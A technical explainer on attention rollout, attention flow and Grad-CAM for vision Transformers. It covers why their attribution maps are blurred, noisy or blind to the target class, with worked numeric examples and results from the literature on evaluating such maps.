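# Attention rollout and Grad-CAM on vision Transformers: why their maps are noisy or ignore the class, and how to evaluate attribution maps

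## Vision Transformers and attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score, usually drawn as a colour overlay, that is meant to show how much that part contributed to a classifier's output. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision Transformers as image classifiers, and two common ways to compute attribution maps for them are attention rollout and Grad-CAM. Attention rollout multiplies the model's attention weights together across layers. It often highlights stretches of background, and it returns the same map whichever class one asks about. Grad-CAM weights the model's internal features by their effect on the score of a chosen class, so its map can differ between classes. However, it was designed for convolutional networks, and its result on a Transformer depends on how one adapts it.

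People use attribution maps to check whether a model relies on the right evidence. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a horse detector with excellent test accuracy on a standard set of labelled photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a class score backward through a model and divide it among the inputs. For some horse pictures, most of the score fell on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

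That classifier was not a Transformer, but the same concern applies to vision Transformers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models that exploit such shortcuts are also common in safety-critical medical tasks. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision Transformers. Researchers often use the technique to support claims about model behaviour. A map that cannot change with the class is of little use for such claims. It might have highlighted the source tag, but it could not have shown that the tag supported "horse" rather than "car".

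### From pixels to a class score

A vision Transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch token. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, that vector also happens to have 768 entries. The model then puts a class token at the start of the sequence. This extra vector starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no place in it. The model also adds a position embedding to every token, a learned vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. So 196 + 1 = 197 tokens enter the first layer.

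ViT-Base has twelve layers, each made of an attention block and an MLP block. If Z stands for the table of 197 token vectors, one layer computes:

Z′ = Z + Attention(LN(Z))

Z″ = Z′ + MLP(LN(Z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which gives each token's vector a standard mean and spread before a block processes it. The "Z +" and "Z′ +" are residual connections. Each block adds its output to the token vectors instead of replacing them, so the information a token brings into a layer can also pass through directly. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. Only the attention block moves information between tokens.

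It does so with three shorter vectors, which the model computes from each token by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and puts the 197 results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one. The token then receives the weighted sum of all the value vectors. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and d for the length of a query:

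A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

A is the attention matrix. Each row contains one token's attention weights over all tokens, including itself, and sums to one.

ViT-Base runs this computation twelve times in parallel in every layer. Each run is a head, with its own learned matrices and with queries, keys and values of 64 entries. Another learned matrix combines the heads' outputs into one vector per token. With twelve layers, the model produces 144 attention matrices for each image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image while others attend mainly to nearby patches, and that most heads in the second half of the network attend widely. Each patch token keeps its position in the sequence through every layer, but it soon contains information from other patches as well.

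After the last layer, the classifier normalises the class token's final vector and multiplies it by a weight matrix. This gives one logit per class, the raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The classifier doesn't use the other 196 final vectors, so a patch can affect the answer only through attention, which carries its information to the class token either directly or through other tokens in earlier layers.

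Vision Transformers can also classify from the average of the final patch tokens instead of a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well once the learning rate is retuned. It also makes a class-specific map easy to get. If the classifier is linear, the class score is the average of the scores it would give each patch token separately, so one can plot those scores as a map, as *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out. However, each score belongs to a token position, and by the final layer attention has mixed in content from other positions. Newer model families have mostly dropped the class token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on seven Transformer-type models, of which only the plain ViT had a class token. It left rollout undefined for the other six because rollout needs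 a class token to produce its map.

### What an attribution map claims

Attribution maps are older than vision Transformers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used them for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. The paper ranked an image's pixels by their influence on the network's score for a given class. In a linear model, each pixel has a fixed weight, and the size of that weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so it used the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, computed at the given image. A pixel ranks high if changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

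Later methods measure influence differently, but their maps are still meant to explain the score of a particular class, called the target class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) note in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the target class need not be the one the model predicted. For example, one may want to know what in a picture counted towards "cat" when the model answered "dog".

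Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat maps of this kind as claims, which can be false, about which parts of the input matter more to the decision. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who already understood how the model decides would not need the map. They also point out that such maps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. For example, if a model answers "dog" only when it finds both an ear and a snout, a map with one score per patch cannot show that the model needs both.

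Localization is a separate property that measures how well the high scores fall on the object that bears the class name. A faithful map of the horse detector localizes badly because it puts its high scores on the source tag. A map that covered the horse would localize well and please most viewers, but it would be wrong about the model.

An attribution map that highlights a shortcut does not prove that the model uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. A watermark appeared mostly on dogs in one training set, equally often on both animals in another, and not at all in a third. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how much of the attribution score fell on the watermark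 area, while its association with one class in training explained at most 3 percent. The methods included LRP with the settings from the horse study, but not rollout or Grad-CAM, so the result does not transfer directly to those two. It does show why cutting and pasting the tag mattered so much in the horse study, since the map alone could only have suggested that the model used the tag.

### Noise, and two ways of missing the class

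Complaints about attribution maps tend to run together faults that have different causes and need different repairs.

Noise means high scores on patches that did not affect the output. Identifying it requires evidence from outside the map that the model did not rely on those patches. A bright spot on empty background can look like noise even when the classifier is using that part of the image, as it was with the source tag.

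A method is class-agnostic if no class appears in its formula. For a given model and image, its map is the same for every target class. Rollout is class-agnostic because it uses nothing from the output layer, as *There is More to Attention* (2025) observes. The paper also finds rollout noisy and proposes a filter that suppresses much of the background signal. The filtered maps are still class-agnostic, which shows that noise and class-agnosticism are separate problems. To make the maps depend on the target class, the paper has to multiply the attention weights by gradients of that class.

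Rollout's lack of class information matters more for some images than for others. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies rollout to bird photographs that each contain a single labelled object, and argues that a class-agnostic map of these images is still informative about where the model focuses. That seems fair, as long as readers don't take the map to explain why the model chose one species over another.

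A class-insensitive method takes the class as an input but returns nearly the same map for every class. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike. Rudin objects partly to how researchers present their methods. If they show only the map for the correct label, a reader sees a highlighted dog and cannot tell that the map for every other label would highlight it too.

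Terminology varies across the literature. Chefer and colleagues call several gradient methods "class-agnostic" because their maps look similar in practice for all classes, but this report calls those methods class-insensitive. Readers can tell whether a method is class-agnostic from its formula, but they have to measure how class-insensitive it is, and the result may vary with the model.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested in *CASE* whether attribution maps differ between classes. For each image, they drew one map for the model's most likely class and one for the runner-up, then measured the overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed on three of four convolutional networks. It passed on the fourth, DenseNet, but failed there too when they computed the map from a different layer.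 Class-insensitivity therefore depends on the combination of method, model and layer, so general claims about Grad-CAM are too broad even for convolutional networks.

This test is hard to interpret when the two most likely classes are similar, as they often are. Maps for two breeds of terrier, for example, should overlap because the same dog is the evidence for both. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a measure that compares the highest-scoring class with the lowest-scoring one instead. This avoids comparing similar classes, but the image may contain no evidence for the lowest-scoring class, and it is unclear what a good map should look like in that case. The test is easier to interpret on images with two different objects in different places.

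### A dog and a cat

The smallest such image has one dog patch and one cat patch. A vision Transformer then has three tokens: the class token, the dog token and the cat token. Give its last layer two heads, in which the class token reads with these weights:

| | class token | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each line is one row of a 3 × 3 attention matrix, and its entries sum to one. The rows for the dog and cat tokens are missing because, in the last layer, they affect only vectors that the classifier doesn't use.

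Head 1 takes most of its input from the dog patch and head 2 from the cat patch. If the model recognises each animal from its own patch, a faithful map should favour the dog patch when the target class is "dog" and the cat patch when it is "cat". The six weights in the table are the same for both classes. They determine how much of each value vector the class token receives, but the effect on the "dog" and "cat" logits also depends on what those vectors contain and on the weights that come after them.

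## How attention rollout works and why it ignores the class

Each token in a vision Transformer starts as one image patch, but attention mixes in information from other patches as it passes through the layers. A last-layer weight of 0.4 on the token that started as a dog patch is therefore not a weight of 0.4 on the patch itself. Attention rollout traces the weights back through all the layers to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it for language models, along with a related method called attention flow.

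### The first test

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer, with six layers of eight attention heads each, to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb is singular, so the model should rely on "key" rather than "cabinets". Like a ViT, the model classified from a class token, and its accuracy was 96 percent.

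To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for unknown words and recorded how much the model's probability for the correct answer changed, a method they call blank-out. They then compared the blank-out ranking of words with the attention ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Over 2,000 sentences, the average correlation at the last layer was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention (the class token's weights in that layer alone). The gap was smaller when they used the gradients of the output with respect to the input as the reference, with 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention.

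These results give rollout only limited support. It clearly beat late-layer attention but hardly beat raw attention from the first layer, which already had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on 100 sentences from a sentiment task. There, both methods correlated only weakly with input gradients, at about 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

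The verb task also could not have revealed that rollout ignores the class, because it has only two answers, whose probabilities sum to one. Blanking out a word changes both probabilities by the same amount in opposite directions, so the words that matter most for "singular" also matter most for "plural". In an image classifier with a thousand classes, the regions that matter most can differ from class to class.

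Within the year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to images to illustrate where their vision Transformer attends. They concluded that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. Rollout is still in use, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) includes it in the training objective for fine-tuning a vision Transformer towards human patterns of attention.

### From attention matrices to a map

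For a ViT-Base with 196 patches, the computation has five steps:

1. In each layer, average the twelve heads' attention matrices into one matrix Ā.
2. Mix this average half-and-half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: Â = ½Ā + ½I.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â₁₂Â₁₁ … Â₁.
4. Take the class token's row of R and drop its first entry, the class token's score for itself. This leaves one score per patch.
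5. Arrange the 196 scores in a 14 × 14 grid, enlarge it to 224 × 224 pixels by interpolation, and rescale it so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1.

The second step represents the residual connection. If attention only averaged the token vectors Z, a layer would compute Z + ĀZ = (I + Ā)Z. The rows of I + Ā sum to two, so they are halved to sum to one. The equal shares of I and Ā therefore come from this normalisation, not from measurements of a model. Chefer and colleagues omit the halving, which multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the finished map unchanged.

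The order of multiplication matters. With the last layer's matrix on the left, the class token's row of R uses only the class token's row from that matrix. In the reverse order, it would also use the last-layer rows of the patch tokens, which don't affect the classifier's output.

Two layers are enough to show the computation on the dog-and-cat image. In the last layer, the class token's attention row, averaged over the two heads, is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for the class token, dog and cat, respectively. The table adds a first layer and shows each row before and after mixing.

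| Row | Head average | Mixed with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, class token | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) |
| First layer, dog token | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| First layer, cat token | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Last layer, class token | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |

Multiplying the last-layer row by the three first-layer rows gives the patch scores:

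dog: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.34

cat: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28

Each product multiplies the weights along one path through the network, and rollout adds the products. For the dog patch, the first path runs through the class token, which attended to the dog patch in the first layer. The second runs through the dog token itself, and the third through the cat token, which attended slightly to the dog patch. The full row is (0.38, 0.34, 0.28), which again sums to one.

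To make the map, we drop the class token's own score of 0.38, although it is the largest of the three, and rescale the other two so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The dog's 0.34 becomes 1 and the cat's 0.28 becomes 0, so the dog appears at full brightness and the cat doesn't appear at all. With 196 patches the effect is less extreme, but a patch's brightness still shows only where its score falls between the lowest and highest in that image.

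### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the maximum flow through the network between that token and the class token's final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, the dog patch gets 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.5 and the cat patch gets 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.4. These scores don't have to sum to one, because each patch's flow is computed separately, using the full capacity of the network. In deeper networks, several paths share the same pipe, so finding the maximum takes a dedicated algorithm.

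On the verb task, attention flow agreed with blank-out as well as rollout did (0.70) and agreed with input gradients somewhat better than rollout did (0.61). But attention flow is slower to compute. According to Abnar and Zuidema, rollout's computing time grows with the square of the number of tokens and attention flow's with the fourth power, so doubling the tokens makes rollout take four times as long and attention flow sixteen times. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their image experiments for this reason. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest shrinking the network by merging layers or grouping tokens, at some loss of precision.

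Another difficulty is that when a single flow problem is solved for all input tokens at once, several flows can reach the same maximum but divide it differently among the tokens. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) identifies this problem and adds a term that makes the solution unique. Its method can also build the capacities from gradients of the model's output, which the original attention flow does not use. With attention weights alone as capacities, attention flow is as class-agnostic as rollout.

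### Why the target class cannot change the map

In the example, the dog patch scores 0.34 and the cat patch 0.28 whether the target class is "dog", "cat" or "teapot". The scores don't change because a ViT computes its attention weights before it computes any class scores.

For a given image, attention rollout produces the same map whichever class is chosen, because it uses only the attention matrices and the identity matrix. The model computes each attention matrix before it reaches the classifier head, using the image, the earlier layers, and the query and key matrices of the current layer. The head then multiplies its weight matrix W by the class token's final normalised vector z to give the logits. The logit for class c uses row c of W, so choosing another class changes the row but none of the matrices that rollout uses.

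Two models that differ only in the classifier head therefore have identical rollout maps for every image. If the "dog" and "cat" rows of W are swapped, a model that used to answer "dog" now answers "cat", but the rollout scores are still 0.34 and 0.28. Filling W with random numbers would not change them either. Changing the value matrices or the MLP block of the last layer can also alter the model's answers without affecting the map, because these parts too act after the last attention matrix.

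The model computes all its logits from the same class token vector. The class token's row in the rollout matrix describes what went into that vector and doesn't depend on how the head uses it. The row therefore doesn't explain why the model chose a particular class, although the name "class token" may suggest that it does.

Training still shapes the map. A model that learned to classify animals will probably attend to animals, so on a photograph with one animal, the rollout map may well fall on it. But the map would fall on the animal for every target class, including classes that the animal is evidence against.

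Rollout produces the same map for every class, so its evaluation scores don't depend on which class is chosen. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) removed pixels in the order given by each method's map and tracked the model's accuracy, once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class. For most methods the two results differed slightly. On ImageNet, for example, Grad-CAM scored 43.84 and 44.06 when the least important pixels were removed first. Rollout scored 43.23 both times, and its paired scores were also identical in every other such test in the paper.

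Several later methods make the map class-specific by weighting the attention matrices with gradients of a class logit, though the result is no longer rollout in the original sense.

### What else the formula leaves out

Attention multiplies each value vector by a weight before passing it to a token, but rollout uses only the weight. A patch with a high weight and a very short value vector therefore gets a high score even though it contributes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues argue that this happens with background regions in vision Transformers, and that some objects get little attention, and so a low score, despite having a large effect.

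Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, measured how much such omissions degrade rollout on BERT, a language model. They kept rollout's multiplication across layers but changed the matrices being multiplied. One variant replaced each attention weight with the length of the vector that one token passes to another. Another replaced the half-and-half mix with a residual share computed from the model. The table shows the average rank correlation between each variant and a gradient-based measure of word importance.

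| What goes into each layer's matrix | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, computed residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with both layer normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

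Standard rollout had almost no relation to the gradient measure, and on the sentiment task the two rankings tended to disagree. Vector lengths made the largest single difference on two of the three tasks. The gradient measure is also an attribution method, so a high correlation with it shows that two methods agree, not necessarily that they are faithful. It is also unclear how well these results apply to images. Wu and colleagues added the lengths and directions of transformed tokens to a version of rollout on ViT-Base that already used class gradients. The share of correctly labelled pixels in a segmentation test rose from 76.3 to 78.2 percent. The gradient of a logit with respect to an attention weight already depends on the value vector, so this small gain doesn't show that plain rollout loses little on images by omitting lengths and directions.

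*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes rollout's noisy maps partly to ignoring skip connections, another name for residual connections, but the identity matrix in the formula represents them. The weakness is that rollout gives the residual connection a share of one half for every token in every layer. Earlier measurements on BERT, cited by Modarressi and colleagues, found that a token's new vector comes mainly from its own old one. In the dog-and-cat example, raising the residual share from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the ratio between the two patches from 1.21 to 1.27, and removing the residual lowers it to 1.10. The patches keep the same order in this small example, but the BERT results show that the order can change a great deal in a real model.

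**MLP blocks and normalisation.** An MLP block can strengthen, weaken or transform what a token has gathered, but rollout does not account for these effects. The resulting error is hard to measure. Even Modarressi and colleagues leave out the MLP's direct effect, because its nonlinear step prevents them from splitting its output into one part per input token. Partial corrections can also make the results worse. When they included only the first of BERT's two normalisations in each layer, the correlation on the sentiment task fell from 0.73 to −0.21. They suspect that the most extreme weights of the two normalisations partly cancel each other out. A ViT normalises before each block, whereas BERT normalises after it, so this result may not apply to images.

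**Differences between heads.** The two heads in the example separate the animals almost perfectly, and averaging them erases the difference. Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to run rollout for a single head of the last layer, averaging the heads only in the layers below. For head 1, the dog patch then scores about 0.47 and the cat patch 0.15. For head 2, the scores are 0.21 and 0.41. *There is More to Attention* keeps heads separate across layers because, when they are averaged, heads with nearly flat attention dilute the signal of the more selective ones. Separate heads still don't solve the class problem, because the scores don't show which head the model uses to recognise dogs. That depends on the value vectors and the classifier head.

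Rollout scores are never negative because attention weights are never negative. Suppose each unit of last-layer attention to the dog patch adds 3 to the "dog" logit and subtracts 1 from the "cat" logit, and the cat patch does the opposite. With a weight of 0.4 on each patch, the dog patch contributes +1.2 to "dog" and the cat patch contributes −0.4. For "cat", the dog patch contributes −0.4 and the cat patch +1.2. Rollout gives both patches positive scores in both cases, so the cat patch appears to support "dog" when it is evidence against "dog". Chefer and colleagues add that positive and negative contributions can produce a high score when they should cancel.

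The original text experiments already showed this. In one sentence, the plural noun "systems" stood between the subject, "article", and the missing verb. The model correctly chose the singular verb, and rollout gave both nouns high scores. Those scores may accurately reflect which words the model drew information from, but they don't show which noun supported the singular verb and which counted against it.

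### Rollout as a description of routing

Many of these objections apply only if one treats rollout as an explanation of a class score. Abnar and Zuidema offered it more modestly, as a diagnostic tool for visualisation and debugging, and warned that it rests on "many simplifying assumptions".

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout on similar grounds. Attention matrices are part of the computation that produced the prediction, and they control how information moves from the patches to the class token. Rollout uses them directly, without gradients. The paper accepts that the map is the same whichever logit is highest, but it also calls the map a property "of the decision itself". That claim is too strong, because replacing the classifier head can reverse the decision without changing the map.

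*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) interprets rollout more cautiously, as a description of how attention spreads information between tokens. It states that rollout is neither a causal explanation nor a faithful attribution for the whole model. The paper applies rollout to Transformers that predict a person's age from blood and other health measurements, with one token per measurement. In these experiments, rollout and a gradient-based method agreed on some of the highest-ranked measurements, but their complete rankings were only weakly correlated.

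Rollout can be badly wrong even as a description of routing. In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) examined DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision Transformer trained without labels. Rola measured the largest difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix, using a coefficient that is 0 if all tokens gathered information from the image in the same proportions and 1 if at least two tokens have no source in common. The coefficient was 0.0022 for the average rollout matrix over 512 images. Averaging over images can only lower it, but an upper bound computed separately for each image still averaged only 0.065.

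If attention worked as rollout assumes, the patch tokens of DINOv2-L would therefore end up nearly interchangeable. They clearly don't, because other systems use them to label individual pixels and to estimate depth from a single photograph. Rola points out that whatever keeps the tokens distinct must lie in the parts that rollout omits or simplifies: the value vectors, the MLP blocks, normalisation and the true strength of the residual connection. Rollout describes routing exactly only for a simplified network whose layers just average tokens, so one has to check how closely each real vision Transformer resembles that network.

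## Why rollout maps are blurred and spotted with background

Rollout maps often have low contrast across most of the image because rollout multiplies a dozen or more attention matrices together. They also often have a few isolated bright patches on plain background, because a handful of background tokens receive a large share of the attention in many trained vision Transformers.

### What repeated multiplication does

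The mixed matrices that rollout multiplies are row-stochastic: no entry is negative and each row sums to one. In a product of two such matrices, each row is a weighted average of the rows of the right-hand matrix. These averages differ less than the original rows did, so extra layers tend to make the rows of the product more alike. In the limit, all 197 rows would be the same and the matrix would have rank one.

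The coefficient that Rola measured for DINOv2-L, called the Dobrushin coefficient, shows how far a matrix is from that state. For a row-stochastic matrix P, it is

κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|

Half the sum is the share of weight that must move to turn row i into row k, and the coefficient is the largest such share over all pairs of rows. In the first layer of the dog-and-cat example, the mixed rows of the dog and cat tokens are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). They differ by 0.85 in two entries, so κ = ½(0.85 + 0.85) = 0.85.

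Two inequalities connect the coefficient to depth:

κ(PQ) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q)

κ(½I + ½A) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

The first, the product bound, limits the coefficient of the whole rollout to the product of its layers' coefficients. The second covers the half-and-half mix with the identity matrix, which keeps the rows different from one another because half of each token's weight stays on that token. Biccari and colleagues also prove that, with n tokens, the coefficient of a mixed matrix is at least (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). For 197 tokens that is 0.497, so each layer can shrink the bound by about half at most.

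Uniform attention reaches almost exactly that speed. If every token gives a weight of 1/197 to every token in every layer, the rows of A are identical and κ(A) = 0. After A is mixed with the identity matrix, the rows differ only by an extra ½ at each token's own position. This extra weight halves with each further layer, reaching 1/4096 after twelve layers. All patches have the same score in the class token's row, so the map is flat.

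When attention is uniform in every layer, the class token's scores for the patches are already equal after the first layer, so the later layers have no useful signal to change. Suppose instead that the first layer separates the patches well and only the eleven later layers are uniform. The class token's row in the final rollout is then 1/2048 its own first-layer row and 2047/2048 the average of all first-layer rows. The map would show how much attention each patch received from all tokens on average, and almost nothing specific to the class token.

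### How close real models come

Biccari and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the coefficient is small. Let v be the average of the n rows of a rollout matrix R. The absolute differences between any row and v then add up to at most 2κ(R)(n − 1)/n. If κ(R) is 0.001, for example, the differences for each row add up to at most about 0.002, so starting the rollout from a token in the corner of the image would give nearly the same scores as starting from the class token.

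They measured the coefficient in their age-prediction Transformers, which had 3 to 20 layers. The values are for rollout matrices averaged over the data.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | Value under uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

From 3 to 20 layers, the coefficient fell by a factor of about 1.98 per added layer, almost as fast as uniform attention allows. Prediction accuracy barely changed with depth, even though the deeper models' rollout rows were practically identical.

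Rows can be identical without being uniform. The coefficient is 0 when every row is uniform, but also when every row puts all its weight on the same token. In the trained age models, the absolute differences between the shared row and a uniform row added up to between 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.018 in models with random weights. Training had made the shared row more uneven, but only by shifting 7 or 8 percent of the weight.

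A shared row can also contain useful information about an image. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, multiplied a single attention matrix by itself until all its rows were the same. The resulting row, which they call TokenRank after Google's PageRank algorithm for web pages, ranks a token highly if it receives attention from tokens that themselves receive a lot. Adding the identity matrix slows the convergence but leads to the same final row. To test the ranking, they blocked the highest-ranked tokens in vision Transformers and recorded how much classification accuracy remained as they blocked more. A smaller area under this curve means that the ranking found more influential tokens. On average over plain ViT classifiers, the area was 0.26 for TokenRank, 0.33 for a ranking by the class token's attention and 0.79 for random tokens. Rollout multiplies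 different matrices from different layers, so its shared row isn't the same as TokenRank, but the result shows that convergence alone does not make a map uninformative.

The age models had no image patches, and vision Transformers seem to converge more slowly. Rola first examined when the single-layer inequality is exact. It is exact when, for at least one pair of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Two tokens that attend only to each other violate this condition. Their attention rows do not overlap, so κ(A) = 1 and the inequality allows a coefficient of 1 after mixing. The actual coefficient is 0, because the half-and-half mix turns both rows into (½, ½).

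Random matrices met the condition 24 to 30 percent of the time. Among the patch tokens of trained models, the rate was almost 100 percent in the self-supervised DINOv2 models. It was 91 percent in DeiT-B and 64 percent in ViT-B/16, which were both trained on labelled images. The failures in these two models occurred in the later layers, and most were small.

The bound for the whole rollout is still far too high. For two 12-layer DINOv2 models, it averaged 0.44 and 0.36 per image, while the coefficients of the rollout matrices averaged over images were 0.093 and 0.075. For the 24-layer model, the bound was about thirty times too large. The excess comes from the product bound and from averaging over images, so finding out how blurred a rollout is requires multiplying the matrices and measuring the result, rather than measuring each layer separately.

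Multiplication blurs the maps of a 12-layer vision Transformer but still leaves substantial differences between rows. Averaging over images can only lower the coefficient, so the typical value for a single image in the smallest DINOv2 model must lie between 0.093 and 0.44. Uniform attention would give 0.0002. Blurring is a more serious problem in the 24-layer DINOv2-L, whose coefficient is far smaller.

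### Background patches that attract attention

When the rows of a rollout matrix have partly converged, the class token's map depends heavily on which patches receive attention from many tokens. In many vision Transformers, some of these patches show only sky, wall or grass.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues linked the background spots to high-norm tokens, a few patch tokens whose vectors have a far greater length, or norm, than the rest. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) gives the cutoff for the 40-layer DINOv2 model as a norm of 150. High-norm tokens occur in both supervised and self-supervised models, mostly in uninformative background. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models reuse these tokens for internal computation, since a patch that looks like its neighbours adds little information.

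In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to more models. To see what a token's final vector contains, they trained linear models to recover information from one token at a time. In each model, they counted the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. The table shows the results for the largest DINOv2 model and for OpenCLIP-B, a smaller model trained to match images with captions.

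| Information recovered from one token | DINOv2-G, ordinary | DINOv2-G, high-norm | OpenCLIP-B, ordinary | OpenCLIP-B, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 45.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Pixels of its patch (error) | 337 | 926 | 573 | 984 |
| Class of the image (accuracy) | 50.0% | 68.3% | 59.2% | 69.5% |

In both DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-B, high-norm tokens contain less information about their own pixels than ordinary tokens do, and more about the image as a whole. In DINOv2-G they have also lost most of the information about their position. In OpenCLIP-B, however, the position test recovered the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones, although with a larger average error.

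Darcet and colleagues removed high-norm tokens from the image by adding registers, which are extra learned input tokens that correspond to no patch. During training, the registers take over the role of the high-norm patch tokens, and the attention maps become smoother. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for DINOv2-G. ImageNet accuracy also rose from 86.9 to 87.3 percent.

A rollout for a model with registers includes a column for each register, but registers have no position on the patch grid. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), which uses rollout to find relevant image regions for a robot controller, therefore leaves them out of the map. Attention that would otherwise have produced a bright background patch goes to a register instead, so it doesn't appear in the map.

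### Moving high-norm tokens without retraining

Registers originally required training a model from scratch. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to add one to an already trained model. They tracked the largest token norm across the layers of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images. High-norm tokens appeared after the MLP block of layer 6, and strong attention from the class token to single patches appeared only after that. In that block, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches.

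Editing these neurons moves the high-norm tokens. For each neuron, Jiang and colleagues copied its highest activation to a position of their choice and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The large norm and the strong attention then appeared at the chosen position. When they chose an extra token outside the image, it worked much like a trained register, and the model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent when it classified images by matching them to class names. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model needs the high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be at image patches.

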